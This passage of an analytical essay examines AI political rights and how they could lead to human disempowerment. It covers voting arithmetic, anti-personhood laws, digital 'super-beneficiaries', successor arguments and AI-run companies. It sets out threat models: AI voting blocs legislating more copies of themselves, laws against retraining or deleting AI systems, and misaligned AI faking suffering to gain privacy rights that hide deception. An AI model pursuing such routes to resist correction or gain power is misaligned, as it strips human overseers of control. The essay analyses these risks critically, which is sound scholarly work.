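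The calculation also assumes that humans are evenly divided. A bloc that could decide a close vote would have almost no effect on a lopsided one. If a million people voted as respondents answered in the June 2026 poll, and those who were unsure did not vote, they would reject legal rights for AI by 770,000 votes to 110,000. A bloc would need more than 660,000 members to overturn that result. AI voters would therefore find it hardest to win a direct vote on their own status.

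### Turning votes into laws

A bloc can get what it wants by trading its support, even if it could not win a direct vote. Two parties that expect a close election both have a reason to court any group that reliably delivers 3% of the vote, and the group can ask in return for something most humans have no opinion about. Small human parties have benefited from this position. In West Germany, the Free Democrats rarely won much more than a tenth of the vote, yet they sat in most governments, with partners on both the right and the left. This is not generally regarded as a loss of control, because the party's members were citizens who shared other people's interests, such as family and pensions, and its voters could desert it.

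AI voters with the right to campaign could also change how humans vote. In the example, if one human in a hundred switches from no to yes, the margin moves by 20,000 votes, ten times the smallest bloc in the table. AI systems have already out-argued expert humans in written conversation, though the effects on opinion mostly faded within months. A campaign lasts only weeks, so this fading might matter less in an election than in a long struggle over public opinion.

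The laws that would matter most for control could look technical, or even humane. For example, a rule against retraining an AI voter without its consent would stop developers from using a method they rely on to correct misaligned systems. The rule would still be appealing, since no decent government would rewrite a citizen's mind. Making it a crime to delete a registered system would protect its vote as well as its life. A law on who may create new AI systems would also determine who can create new voters.

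AI systems that can vote could use their votes to loosen the limits on copying and so gain more votes, even if every voter has only one vote and every step follows the proper procedure. Suppose that the bloc of 34,000 wins a law allowing each system that can vote to register one copy of itself. It then has 68,000 members and decides 83% of ballots. If it wins the same concession again, it has 136,000 members and decides more than 99%, while humans still cast 88% of the votes.

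This depends on humans continuing to split evenly while it happens. If they began to vote 60% to 40% against whatever the bloc supported, the human margin would be 200,000 and the bloc would lose. The chain therefore works only if, for some time, the bloc's demands seem too minor or too reasonable to decide how people vote. People do overlook dull legislation for years, but a rule that doubled the number of AI voters would be unusually easy to explain to the public.

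### Why rights would be hard to withdraw

If humans later wanted to withdraw AI systems' political rights, the AI voters would have a say in the decision, and constitutional protection would give their votes much more weight. Suppose that removing a right requires two-thirds of all votes, and that 80% of the million humans want to remove it. Their 800,000 votes are enough only if the whole electorate is no larger than 1,200,000, so a bloc of just over 200,000 AI voters could block the withdrawal. Under simple majority rule, the bloc would need about 600,000.

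How easily the right to vote can be withdrawn also depends on its legal basis. If AI systems are fictional persons, the legislature that created their rights can abolish those rights, at least in principle. If a court has recognised them as natural persons, withdrawing the vote means denying something the law already treats as a fact about them, as it would for a human being. Most people would rightly find that disturbing. Even some who never wanted AI systems to have the vote might oppose taking it away, because governments that disenfranchise whole groups have usually had shameful motives.

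Governments have withdrawn voting rights before. In New Jersey, women who owned enough property could vote from 1776 until 1807, when the legislature restricted the vote to white men. Southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens around 1900, despite a constitutional amendment meant to protect it. Both were injustices, and in both cases the victims lacked other kinds of power to resist with. A formal right is hard to withdraw when its holders also have money or allies, or do work that others cannot do without. AI systems that had the vote but no property or jobs might lose it quite easily. A government would be more reluctant to take it from them if they were running the power grid and the tax office.

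### States that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt the assumption made so far that human votes will keep their force as long as there are enough of them. In their account, humans could lose control without AI systems voting or plotting against them. They think humans keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests in two ways. One is explicit, through voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is implicit, and they think it may be more important. States and markets have to serve people tolerably well because they cannot function without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens when it disappears.

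Their account of the state begins with taxes. Governments depend on what their citizens earn, and wages have made up around 60% of American output for more than a century. A government that relies on taxing wages needs its people to be healthy, educated and willing to pay. Historically, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come mostly from AI profits, and educating the population would cost the government money without bringing in much revenue.

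Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a government cannot mistreat its population too badly while it draws its police and soldiers from that population, because they may refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Replacing them with automated surveillance and weapons would remove this check. It would also make it easier to stop a protest before it grew, which would weaken people's last resort when voting has not worked.

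Today, officials and judges soften or interpret rules as they apply them. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians who pass them and then interpreted them, the law could become too complicated for a person to use or criticise without AI help. Elections would continue and politicians would still appear to decide, but they would choose among options they had not written and could not fully check. Oversight boards would need more AI to review the first AI's work.

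Kulveit and colleagues offer the rentier state as the nearest historical comparison. Such a state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI to behave similarly. They also expect competition to push states in that direction, since a country that kept humans in every role might fall behind its rivals.

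In their view, obvious remedies can make matters worse. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them. Powerful companies can also use their wealth to influence the state and the culture that might restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

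This is an argument from incentives, supported by analogy. No state yet runs on AI labour, and oil states differ from one another. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Pensioners also fit the theory less well. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, but governments are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. The vote may therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least in a country where other people still work and expect to grow old.

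If that is right, the vote becomes more valuable to humans as their work loses value, and giving AI systems the vote would weaken the protection it provides. A government that no longer needed human taxes or soldiers would still have to face human voters. But if AI systems could also vote, they could supply both the government's revenue and its electoral majorities, leaving politicians little reason to look after people. Formal rights would also make humans' loss of influence harder to reverse. A human electorate could decide to tax computing power or reserve certain offices for human beings, but if AI systems could vote, humans might need their agreement first.

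### Would people push back?

The most obvious reason to doubt that lawful political rights would lead to human loss of control is that people would resist, and they have already begun to. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on this, though they disagreed about how fast AI should develop.

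According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, members of twelve state legislatures have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or include related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office.

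Fear of losing control to AI voters explains at most part of this. Idaho passed the first of these laws after a representative, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts. Many sponsors elsewhere have given religious reasons. Opposition based on religious belief may persist whatever AI systems turn out to be like, or it may fade as belief does, but either way it would not change with evidence about the danger.

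The wording of these laws determines which routes they close. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The ban on recognising personhood appears to be aimed at the courts, and would stop a state judge from declaring that an AI system was a person all along. Because the ban covers personhood as a whole, it also rules out rights granted for convenience, such as letting an AI system hold property in its own name. However, a state law cannot stop a federal court from interpreting the federal Constitution, and a later legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary majority.

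The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that every such law closes the question permanently. This overstates the legal position, since a legislature can easily repeal an ordinary statute, but the worry has some force in practice. A ban can outlive the reasons for it when nobody powerful wants to reopen the question, and an AI system without personhood cannot go to court to challenge it. Denying rights can therefore become entrenched, as granting them can. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, the people who could correct the mistake would be those who benefited from it.

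Resistance would also be easiest before AI systems could vote, when humans would need only to refuse them the vote. Once AI systems could vote, humans would have to organise against voters who already had a legitimate place in politics, and elections might turn into contests between humans and machines. A government that depended on AI systems to run its services would have reason to avoid such a contest.

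### Limits in the constitution, and help from other machines

A constitution could, for example, reserve the vote for humans or cap the combined weight of AI votes, so that making more copies of an AI system would not shift the balance. A supermajority requirement can let a minority of AI voters block the withdrawal of their rights, but it would protect humans if the limit were in place first. If changing the limit required the approval of two-thirds of human voters, AI systems could not remove it without persuading people.

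Written limits work only if somebody interprets and enforces them, a weakness that Kulveit and colleagues help to explain. If human judges and officials come to rely on AI systems for research, drafting and advice, a clause that reserves power for humans could stay in force but be interpreted more and more narrowly. Keeping the clause effective would require people who can still judge for themselves whether a ruling departs from it.

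People would have AI systems of their own to help them respond to AI voters. Some of these systems would be willing to serve and others would have no experiences at all, and they might be as capable as self-determining AIs. An assistant could read a bill overnight and warn a citizen that an obscure clause on copying would double the number of AI voters. It could also help volunteers organise and answer an AI campaigner's arguments at the same speed. This would make it much harder for a bloc of AI voters to win changes that nobody had noticed, which is one of the weakest steps in the chain from political rights to loss of control.

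But assistants cannot vote on their owners' behalf. If representation depended on the number of enfranchised minds, humans with excellent assistants could still be outvoted. The assistants might also not be impartial. A few companies make the leading models, so a citizen's assistant and an AI voter could be copies of the same model and share its blind spots, as the manager and the shopkeeper did in Anthropic's trial. Such an assistant might overlook the clause or see nothing wrong with it.

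## Would the danger remain if AI systems shared human values?

Caviola argues that humans could be displaced even if developers trained AI systems to care about what people care about. Such systems would have little reason to vote against their human neighbours, so giving them political rights might look safe. But he speculates that minds with exactly our values might conclude that the resources that keep biological humans alive would do more good if they went to digital minds. His argument requires machines whose lives can go well or badly for them, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes as largely hypothetical for now.

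AI systems that shared human values might still endanger people. Human morality has an impartial side, on which people should help wherever help does the most good, and a partial side, on which they may put their own families and countries first. A digital mind that copied the impartial side might favour digital minds because they needed fewer resources to keep happy, and one that copied the partial side might favour them because they were its own kind. Only a particular concern for humans would protect people, and a mind could lack that while agreeing with us about almost everything else.

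Caviola imagines a group of people who could live good lives only at a cost of a trillion dollars. He suggests that other people would help up to a point and might then let the group dwindle humanely. Digital minds with the same moral sense might come to see biological humans the same way.

### Servants who do not ask

Caviola contrasts self-determining digital minds with willing digital servants. Both have experiences, but a willing servant is content to be property, does not mind being switched off and wants neither wages nor a vote. If all AI labour came from willing servants, human owners would keep the wealth it produced, and AI systems would not compete with people for political power.

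A government might therefore allow companies to build only servants, but this policy could be hard to sustain. Some people would object that designing a mind to enjoy serving is like breeding human beings to enjoy it, and might press companies to build minds with more self-respect. If servants' preferences were at all flexible, reflection or small changes from copy to copy could also gradually lead them to value independence. Even if servants stayed content and asked for nothing, someone who believed that a billion of them had rich inner lives could still argue for spending public money on them.

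### More well-being from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total well-being, then seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster.

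Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could gain more well-being than humans from the same resources. Two of the least speculative are that software is easy to copy and that computer hardware will probably become much cheaper to maintain than a human body. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

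AI systems might also differ from humans in the quality of their experience. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made pains more intense than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. An engineer would not have to copy this imbalance, or the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could also give a mind well-being by making it want only something that is already true, such as that at least fourteen stars exist.

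Preference strength is harder to compare across minds. A being's choices show how much it wants one thing relative to another, but they provide no common scale for comparing two beings, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. The argument from cheap copies avoids most of this difficulty because it depends only on the assumption that a digital mind's life matters about as much as a human's.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The difference matters ethically because someone who refuses to add up benefits across separate individuals can resist the claims of a million ordinary minds more easily than those of one mind with vastly more at stake than any human. It also affects the remedy, since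 limits on copying would address only the case of many minds.

### A shared budget

Suppose a country has 1,000 people, 100,000 digital minds and an annual budget of 1,500 units. One unit keeps either one person or 1,000 digital minds alive for a year, and a year of life is worth as much to each digital mind as to a person. The cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 is invented, since nobody knows what a digital mind would cost.

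If a welfare maximiser moves one unit of its budget from a person to digital minds, it loses one human year of life and gains 1,000 digital years. The gain is as large for the last person as for the first, so the maximiser moves the whole budget. It would do the same with a moderate preference for humans, such as counting a human year as worth 100 digital years, because each unit moved would still lose the equivalent of 100 digital years and gain 1,000.

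Now suppose the law first guarantees a minimum to every existing claimant. People receive 1,000 units and the existing digital minds receive 100. The maximiser controls only the remaining 400, which it spends on 400,000 new minds. The table compares the two rules and adds a country with the same inhabitants and 1,000 times the budget.

| Budget | Rule | People supported | Digital minds supported | Share of the possible years of life lost |
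|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Maximise welfare | 0 | 1,500,000 | None |
| 1,500 | Guarantee the minimum first | 1,000 | 500,000 | 67% |
| 1,500,000 | Maximise welfare | 0 | 1,500,000,000 | None |
| 1,500,000 | Guarantee the minimum first | 1,000 | 1,499,000,000 | 0.07% |

The guarantee has a gap because the new minds exist by the following year and can claim the minimum too. In the poorer country, their claims use up the rest of the budget. If each of the 500,000 minds then made one copy of itself, the guarantee would cost 2,000 units and the country would have only 1,500. Dividing the money equally among all claimants would give each digital mind about one and a half times what it needed and each person about 0.15% of what they needed.

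Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. Equal treatment and the freedom to reproduce are enough to cause the problem, even if nobody is a utilitarian.

They propose controlling the number of claimants. They argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon limit births, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. A restriction that humans would accept in that situation is not obviously unfair to digital minds. In the example, whoever wanted to create a mind would have to pay for its upkeep from outside the budget.

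Favouring humans simply because they are human is harder to defend. States do spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. The argument that people owe more to members of their own community would not help much either, since someone may be closer to a digital assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

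### Why such minds might still treat people well

Caviola thinks digital minds might want to live alongside humans, partly because in a rich enough world, supporting humanity would take almost none of their resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They think people might find this nearly as good as having everything, because digital minds would create astronomical wealth. But the total would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it matched today's whole economy. That would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, or 35 years at 30%, and for most of that time people would be far poorer than they are now.

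Abundance also gives a strict maximiser no reason to be kind. In both countries in the example, the resources that support the 1,000 people could have supported a million years of digital life instead. That loss is a smaller share of the total in the richer country, but it is just as large. Abundance makes kindness easier for minds that already have some other reason to be kind.

Gratitude could be such a reason, if digital minds valued the fact that humans had created and cared for them. But their gratitude would depend on how humans had behaved. A company that created minds for profit and deleted them when a newer version came out would have given them little to be grateful for.

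Digital minds might also feel attached to humans as their ancestors, much as many people willingly spend money on elderly grandparents. But people look after their grandparents only until they die and do not try to create more of them, so digital minds could feel this attachment and still let humanity end with a comfortable last generation. An interest in humans as a rare species might keep some of us alive for longer, though probably not many.

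Respect for law might protect people even from minds that felt nothing for them. Caviola compares humans to the royal families that some countries keep because they are part of the system. This protection fails if digital minds can change the law, which they could do by voting. It might also fail if the cost seemed outrageous. Caviola imagines a peaceful small nation that uses trillions of dollars per person while other countries have urgent problems the money could solve, and suggests some people would think it justified to take some of its resources.

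Shulman and Bostrom suggest making these protections last by creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the settlement with humans and would build the same wish into later generations. Many people would find it disturbing if parents fixed a child's convictions by genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas a parent can leave the matter to nature. That seems right, but if designers had built voters to approve of the settlement, the voters' approval would be no evidence that it was fair.

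### When the values are an imitation

A misaligned system could also pretend to share human values, or to suffer, so that people would give it rights. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) sorts possible futures by whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. It identifies four routes to human disempowerment. Misaligned systems may escape human control regardless of what people believe about consciousness. Cooperation may fail, for example because people sacrifice their own needs to machines that have no needs. AI systems may exploit people's trust, using legal protections to hide deception. Finally, conscious systems may retaliate for mistreatment.

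| Are AI systems conscious? | Does society believe it? | Risk of human disempowerment | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | Medium-high |
| No | Yes | High | Medium |
| Yes | No | Medium | High |
| No | No | Medium | Low |

The overall rating also covers AI suffering, political instability and the danger that cruelty to machines makes people crueller to one another. All the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers rate the risk of disempowerment higher in the two futures where society believes AI is conscious, because AI systems are likely to have rights there.

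An AI system could exploit people's trust gradually. It might describe its distress convincingly, so that users come to care about it and a legislature gives it a right to mental privacy, much like patients' right to medical privacy. That right would stop anyone from examining the system's internal workings, which might have shown that the distress was faked. The description is weak evidence of distress, since a model trained on human writing can imitate the many accounts of pain it contains.

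Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and having one would only partly solve this problem. A system could truly suffer and still lie about its aims, as humans do. Fernandez and colleagues consider whether consciousness brings moral knowledge, which would make conscious systems safer, but they call the link highly uncertain.

Refusing to believe that any machine is conscious is also dangerous. Fernandez and colleagues rate the future in which society wrongly denies AI consciousness as the worst of the four they consider, because billions of minds might suffer without protection. They recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people legitimate power, but it also suggests minimum standards for any minds people do create. One would require that a sentient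 mind be able to express its interests freely and accurately. This would bar developers from training a mind to hide its suffering, though regulators would still struggle to tell whether its reports were accurate.

### Worthy successors

Some people would welcome AI replacing humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gradually gained momentum.

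The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, starts from the widely shared belief that it would be wrong to improve our own lives slightly if this left future generations much worse off, for instance by continuing to heat the planet, even though our choice affects which people are born. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when we would give up little to do so. He then assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that equal ours in every morally relevant way, without the ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires that spoil human lives. Since resources are finite, he concludes that humanity should let itself die out and leave them to such minds.

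Shiller envisions a gradual decline in births and does not defend force or suicide. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or merely a good thing to do. He also answers several objections. If imperfection makes lives richer, designers could build the right amount into artificial minds, whereas humans are unlikely to have that amount by luck. If medicine could perfect human beings, they would still need food and land that artificial minds might not. If human beings add to the world's diversity, a few small communities would be enough to preserve it.

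His first assumption is the most open to challenge. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* asks how many people would want to live longer if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, playing brilliant chess without being aware of it. A world of unconscious machines that made great discoveries might likewise have little value. The commentary was a response to *Human Extinction and AI* by Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), who think humans have intrinsic value and would consider AI successors only under severe threats. It suggests that the effort of creating successors might be better spent on preventing extinction, since an AI strong enough to protect them from a hostile superintelligence could presumably have protected humans too.

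Others question whether successors would have to replace anyone. Sauchelli considers whether some AI systems might count as "us", in which case their survival would not always mean our extinction. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. People could have that benefit and still have children.

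Shiller's argument is also weaker if the world becomes as rich as Shulman and Bostrom expect. Their compromise would give artificial minds 99.99% of resources without human extinction, so extinction would barely increase their share. Shulman and Bostrom also mention the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating superior beings because their claims, once they existed, would override human ones. One can accept Agar's conclusion and still think people would owe such beings fair treatment if somebody created them anyway.

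Shiller's principle applies only when living people would lose comparatively little. He compares attachment to the human species with prejudice in favour of one's own race or sex, but a woman who hopes that her grandchildren will have grandchildren is not denying anyone else's worth. For people like her, even a comfortable end to humanity would be a great loss. An electorate that voted for successors would impose that loss on everyone who voted against it and on children too young to vote.

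## Would refusing AI systems the vote keep them out of politics?

An electorate that feared being outvoted or replaced by AI systems could refuse them the vote, but voters are only one influence on a government. Almost no companies can vote, yet they pay for campaigns and lobbyists, sue over laws that harm them and decide where to put jobs. AI systems could gain the same kind of influence by controlling companies or advising the people who do.

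### A company with no human members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that existing company law might let a computer program control a company that had no human members. His argument concerned the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, do not have to pay its debts. Legislatures let the members write most of an LLC's rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement.

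In Bayern's method, a person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers some money to the company, and then withdraws from it. The program never becomes a legal person, but the company is one. Since nobody else can direct the company, the program can in effect own property, make contracts and go to court. This requires neither a new law nor a court ruling that a machine is a person.

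The withdrawal is the doubtful step. Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern answered that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the model law lists the rules an agreement cannot change and this one is not on the list. If a court disagreed, two such companies could each become the other's only member, so neither would be without one. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2018 that courts are unlikely to read the statutes this way, because no legislature meant to create companies that belonged to nobody. Most judges seem likely to agree with Scherer, but no court appears to have ruled on the question. An ordinary corporation would not work in Delaware, where directors must be human beings.

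Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In a 2018 article on what he called algorithmic entities, he argued that they would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to arrest is the greatest advantage. A company would also give a program an identity, so it could trade without revealing that it was a program. He doubted that any government could stop this. States often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can move quickly to another state or country, and states compete for the registration fees. The forecast about crime was speculative, but it is still hard to find out who controls a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a law that would have made them report their human owners.

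In *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) wrote that excluding AI systems from company law might be desirable but was unlikely to happen, because many jurisdictions would have to change their laws. He added that the same loophole could give personhood to animals. An animal with an LLC would gain very little, because a person would still have to work out what it wanted and write that into the operating agreement, whereas a capable AI system could give the company new instructions every minute.

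A company without members would also have no owner to spend its profits or heirs to divide them. If it began with $1 million and earned 5% a year after inflation, it would have about $130 million after a century, all controlled by the same program. Some American states already let family trusts grow for that long, but a trust has a trustee whom the beneficiaries can sue. In trials so far, AI systems have mostly run small businesses badly, so such a company set up today would probably go bankrupt.

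### Delaware's proposal

Delaware may soon make Bayern's loophole unnecessary. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the legal technology company Norm AI, proposed a new kind of business called the Artificial Intelligence Company. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that the plan draws on a 2023 article in the journal *Science*, which found that the laws of several American states do not expressly forbid AI systems from running companies. Nay co-wrote the article.

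According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Fasken, the company in the draft would have an AI agent as its manager and would need no directors, executives or employees. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Unlike Bayern's company, it would always have a member, who would have to provide enough capital. Beyond that, the member would be liable for the company's debts only after using it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law. But the member could itself be a company, so there might be several companies between the AI-managed company and the nearest human.

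The state would begin with an experiment in which a committee of officials chose which companies to admit during a 30-month period. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Each company would have to tell its business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. According to Arab48, the authorities could suspend a company, revoke its status or ask a court to dissolve it. These powers matter for human control because they would let officials close a company that was behaving badly without first proving a crime.

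Most critics have concentrated on who would pay for harm. *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, quotes the company-law scholar Christopher Bruner, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the damage such companies might do. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable. James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan might protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that he also raised the possibility of federal legislation.

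The draft would let these companies pursue almost any lawful purpose except banking, without having to seek a profit. A company that existed only to campaign for a political cause would seem to qualify, if the committee admitted it.

Delaware also has competitors. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June. The investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to be the first to let people incorporate using an AI agent. LoPucki predicted this kind of competition, which gives each government a reason to act before anyone has resolved the risks.

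As of December 2026 the Delaware proposal is not law. Legislators expect to take it up when they return in January 2027.

### What companies may spend on elections

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the government may not limit what companies spend on supporting or opposing a candidate, provided they act independently of the candidate's campaign. Companies still cannot donate directly to candidates for federal office. Two months later an appeals court applied the same reasoning to groups that collect money for independent campaigning, now known as super PACs, which can accept unlimited sums from companies. Companies can also lobby, and since 1978 they have had a constitutional right to spend on ballot measures.

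An AI agent in charge of a company's bank account could presumably use all these channels. In the French article *Aucun humain aux commandes*, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer whom Comer suspects of helping to draft the Delaware bill, says that an AI system operating as a company could do anything an ordinary company can. He was not discussing elections, but his point applies to them too.

Whether the courts would agree depends on why they protect corporate speech, and the justices in *Citizens United* gave more than one reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, said the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. On that view, it hardly matters who or what decided to buy the advertisement. But Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the Court described companies as associations of citizens, who do not lose their rights by acting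 together. A company with no members is not such an association. A Delaware AI company with one human member comes closer to being one, although that member might know nothing about the advertisement.

The Court has not decided the point. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's decisions might have a weaker claim to protection if its owners had handed them over to an AI system. The lawyer John Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects pressure in the other direction. He thinks a plausible argument for AI personhood could start from the rights corporations already have, because law develops by analogy.

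Disclosure rules would help only a little. Super PACs must report their donors, but a donor can be an LLC whose name reveals nothing about who runs it. A reporter who traced the money to a Delaware company might find an AI agent and another company behind it.

A few small towns in Delaware have let companies and trusts that own local property vote in municipal elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one property manager cast 31 votes through separate LLCs, and the city then changed its rules. These were minor elections, and people cast the votes. But a state that allowed AI-run companies without checking its towns' voting rules might accidentally give AI systems a few votes.

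### Human owners and AI managers

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes creating AI-run companies to make AI systems easier to hold to account. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from other companies. Months later, two FBI agents arrive because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and nobody can say how many AI actors there were.

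They conclude that the law needs two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that a fine or a lost licence falls on the system that misbehaved. They want this because developers and users cannot watch everything an AI system does, and a fine can deter a system with goals whether or not it is conscious.

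Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court. AI systems would run it, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the A-corp's without it. The manager could pass limited permissions down to other AI systems, for example to buy supplies but not to borrow money.

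The certificate establishes thin identity, because every valid act can be traced to an owner. Thick identity would emerge more slowly. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a manager would try to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable aims, and to obey the law because breaking it would cost them money they could use.

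This part of the argument is weaker in politics than in commerce. A company that cares about the law only for its cost will compare the cost of obeying a law with that of changing it, as many human-run companies do now. If $1 million of lobbying would remove a rule that costs $10 million a year, an efficient A-corp would pay for the lobbying. The competition that eliminates wasteful A-corps would favour those that lobbied well.

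Arbel and colleagues list AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment among the objections they answer. The human ownership requirement is the part of their design most relevant to both. If people owned every A-corp, the profits would go to those owners, who could live on them when AI systems did most of the work. That would be an improvement on Bayern's company, whose wealth would belong to no human.

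But owning a company does not bring control of it. Shareholders in large companies have long left decisions to managers, and the owner of a profitable A-corp would have little reason to interfere, especially with political spending that increased the owner's income. A handful of people might also own most of the A-corps. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, companies with wealth of their own can influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them. This could happen even if humans owned all of that wealth.

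The A-corps proposal would still improve on the current situation, in which a person could set up an ordinary LLC, follow an AI system's instructions and tell nobody. Arbel and colleagues would add a public registry, and they think legal mandates are necessary because voluntary adoption would not be enough. Regulators could then at least find the AI-run companies that were paying for political campaigns.

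### The Rights Monster

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reject all such companies. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that almost any right granted to AI systems would start a slide towards human disempowerment.

One question is whether AI systems could qualify as natural persons, as human beings do, or as juristic persons, which are fictional persons like companies. The distinction goes back at least to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of about 1250 treated a monastery as a fictional person with rights of its own but no soul.

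Hoel and Aguirre think AI systems fail the test for natural personhood, which requires a lasting subject with unified experiences, some pleasant and some painful. They consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious because of how engineers build them. They also argue that even if the networks were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem grows as companies run AI systems in swarms.

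*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) summarises their case against juristic personhood. Rights exist to free their holder from control and give it power to act, so granting rights to AI systems means losing control of them. If AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. More limited rights would also be dangerous, because some systems would use them to press for more. AI systems could do this better than companies, since people readily see them as human and they can argue their own case.

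Hoel argues that an AI system in charge of a company would inherit the many rights of persons that companies have won over several hundred years, including the right to give money to super PACs. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want the law to require natural persons to control AI systems. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court. They recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them personhood would be consistent.

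"Inherit" is too strong a word, because a company's rights belong to the company. A chief executive who directs its political spending can lose that power at any time, and so can an AI manager whom the owner can dismiss. Bayern's company is different because nobody remains who could dismiss the program. Delaware's companies would fall somewhere between, depending on how easily a member could replace the agent and whether the member was paying attention.

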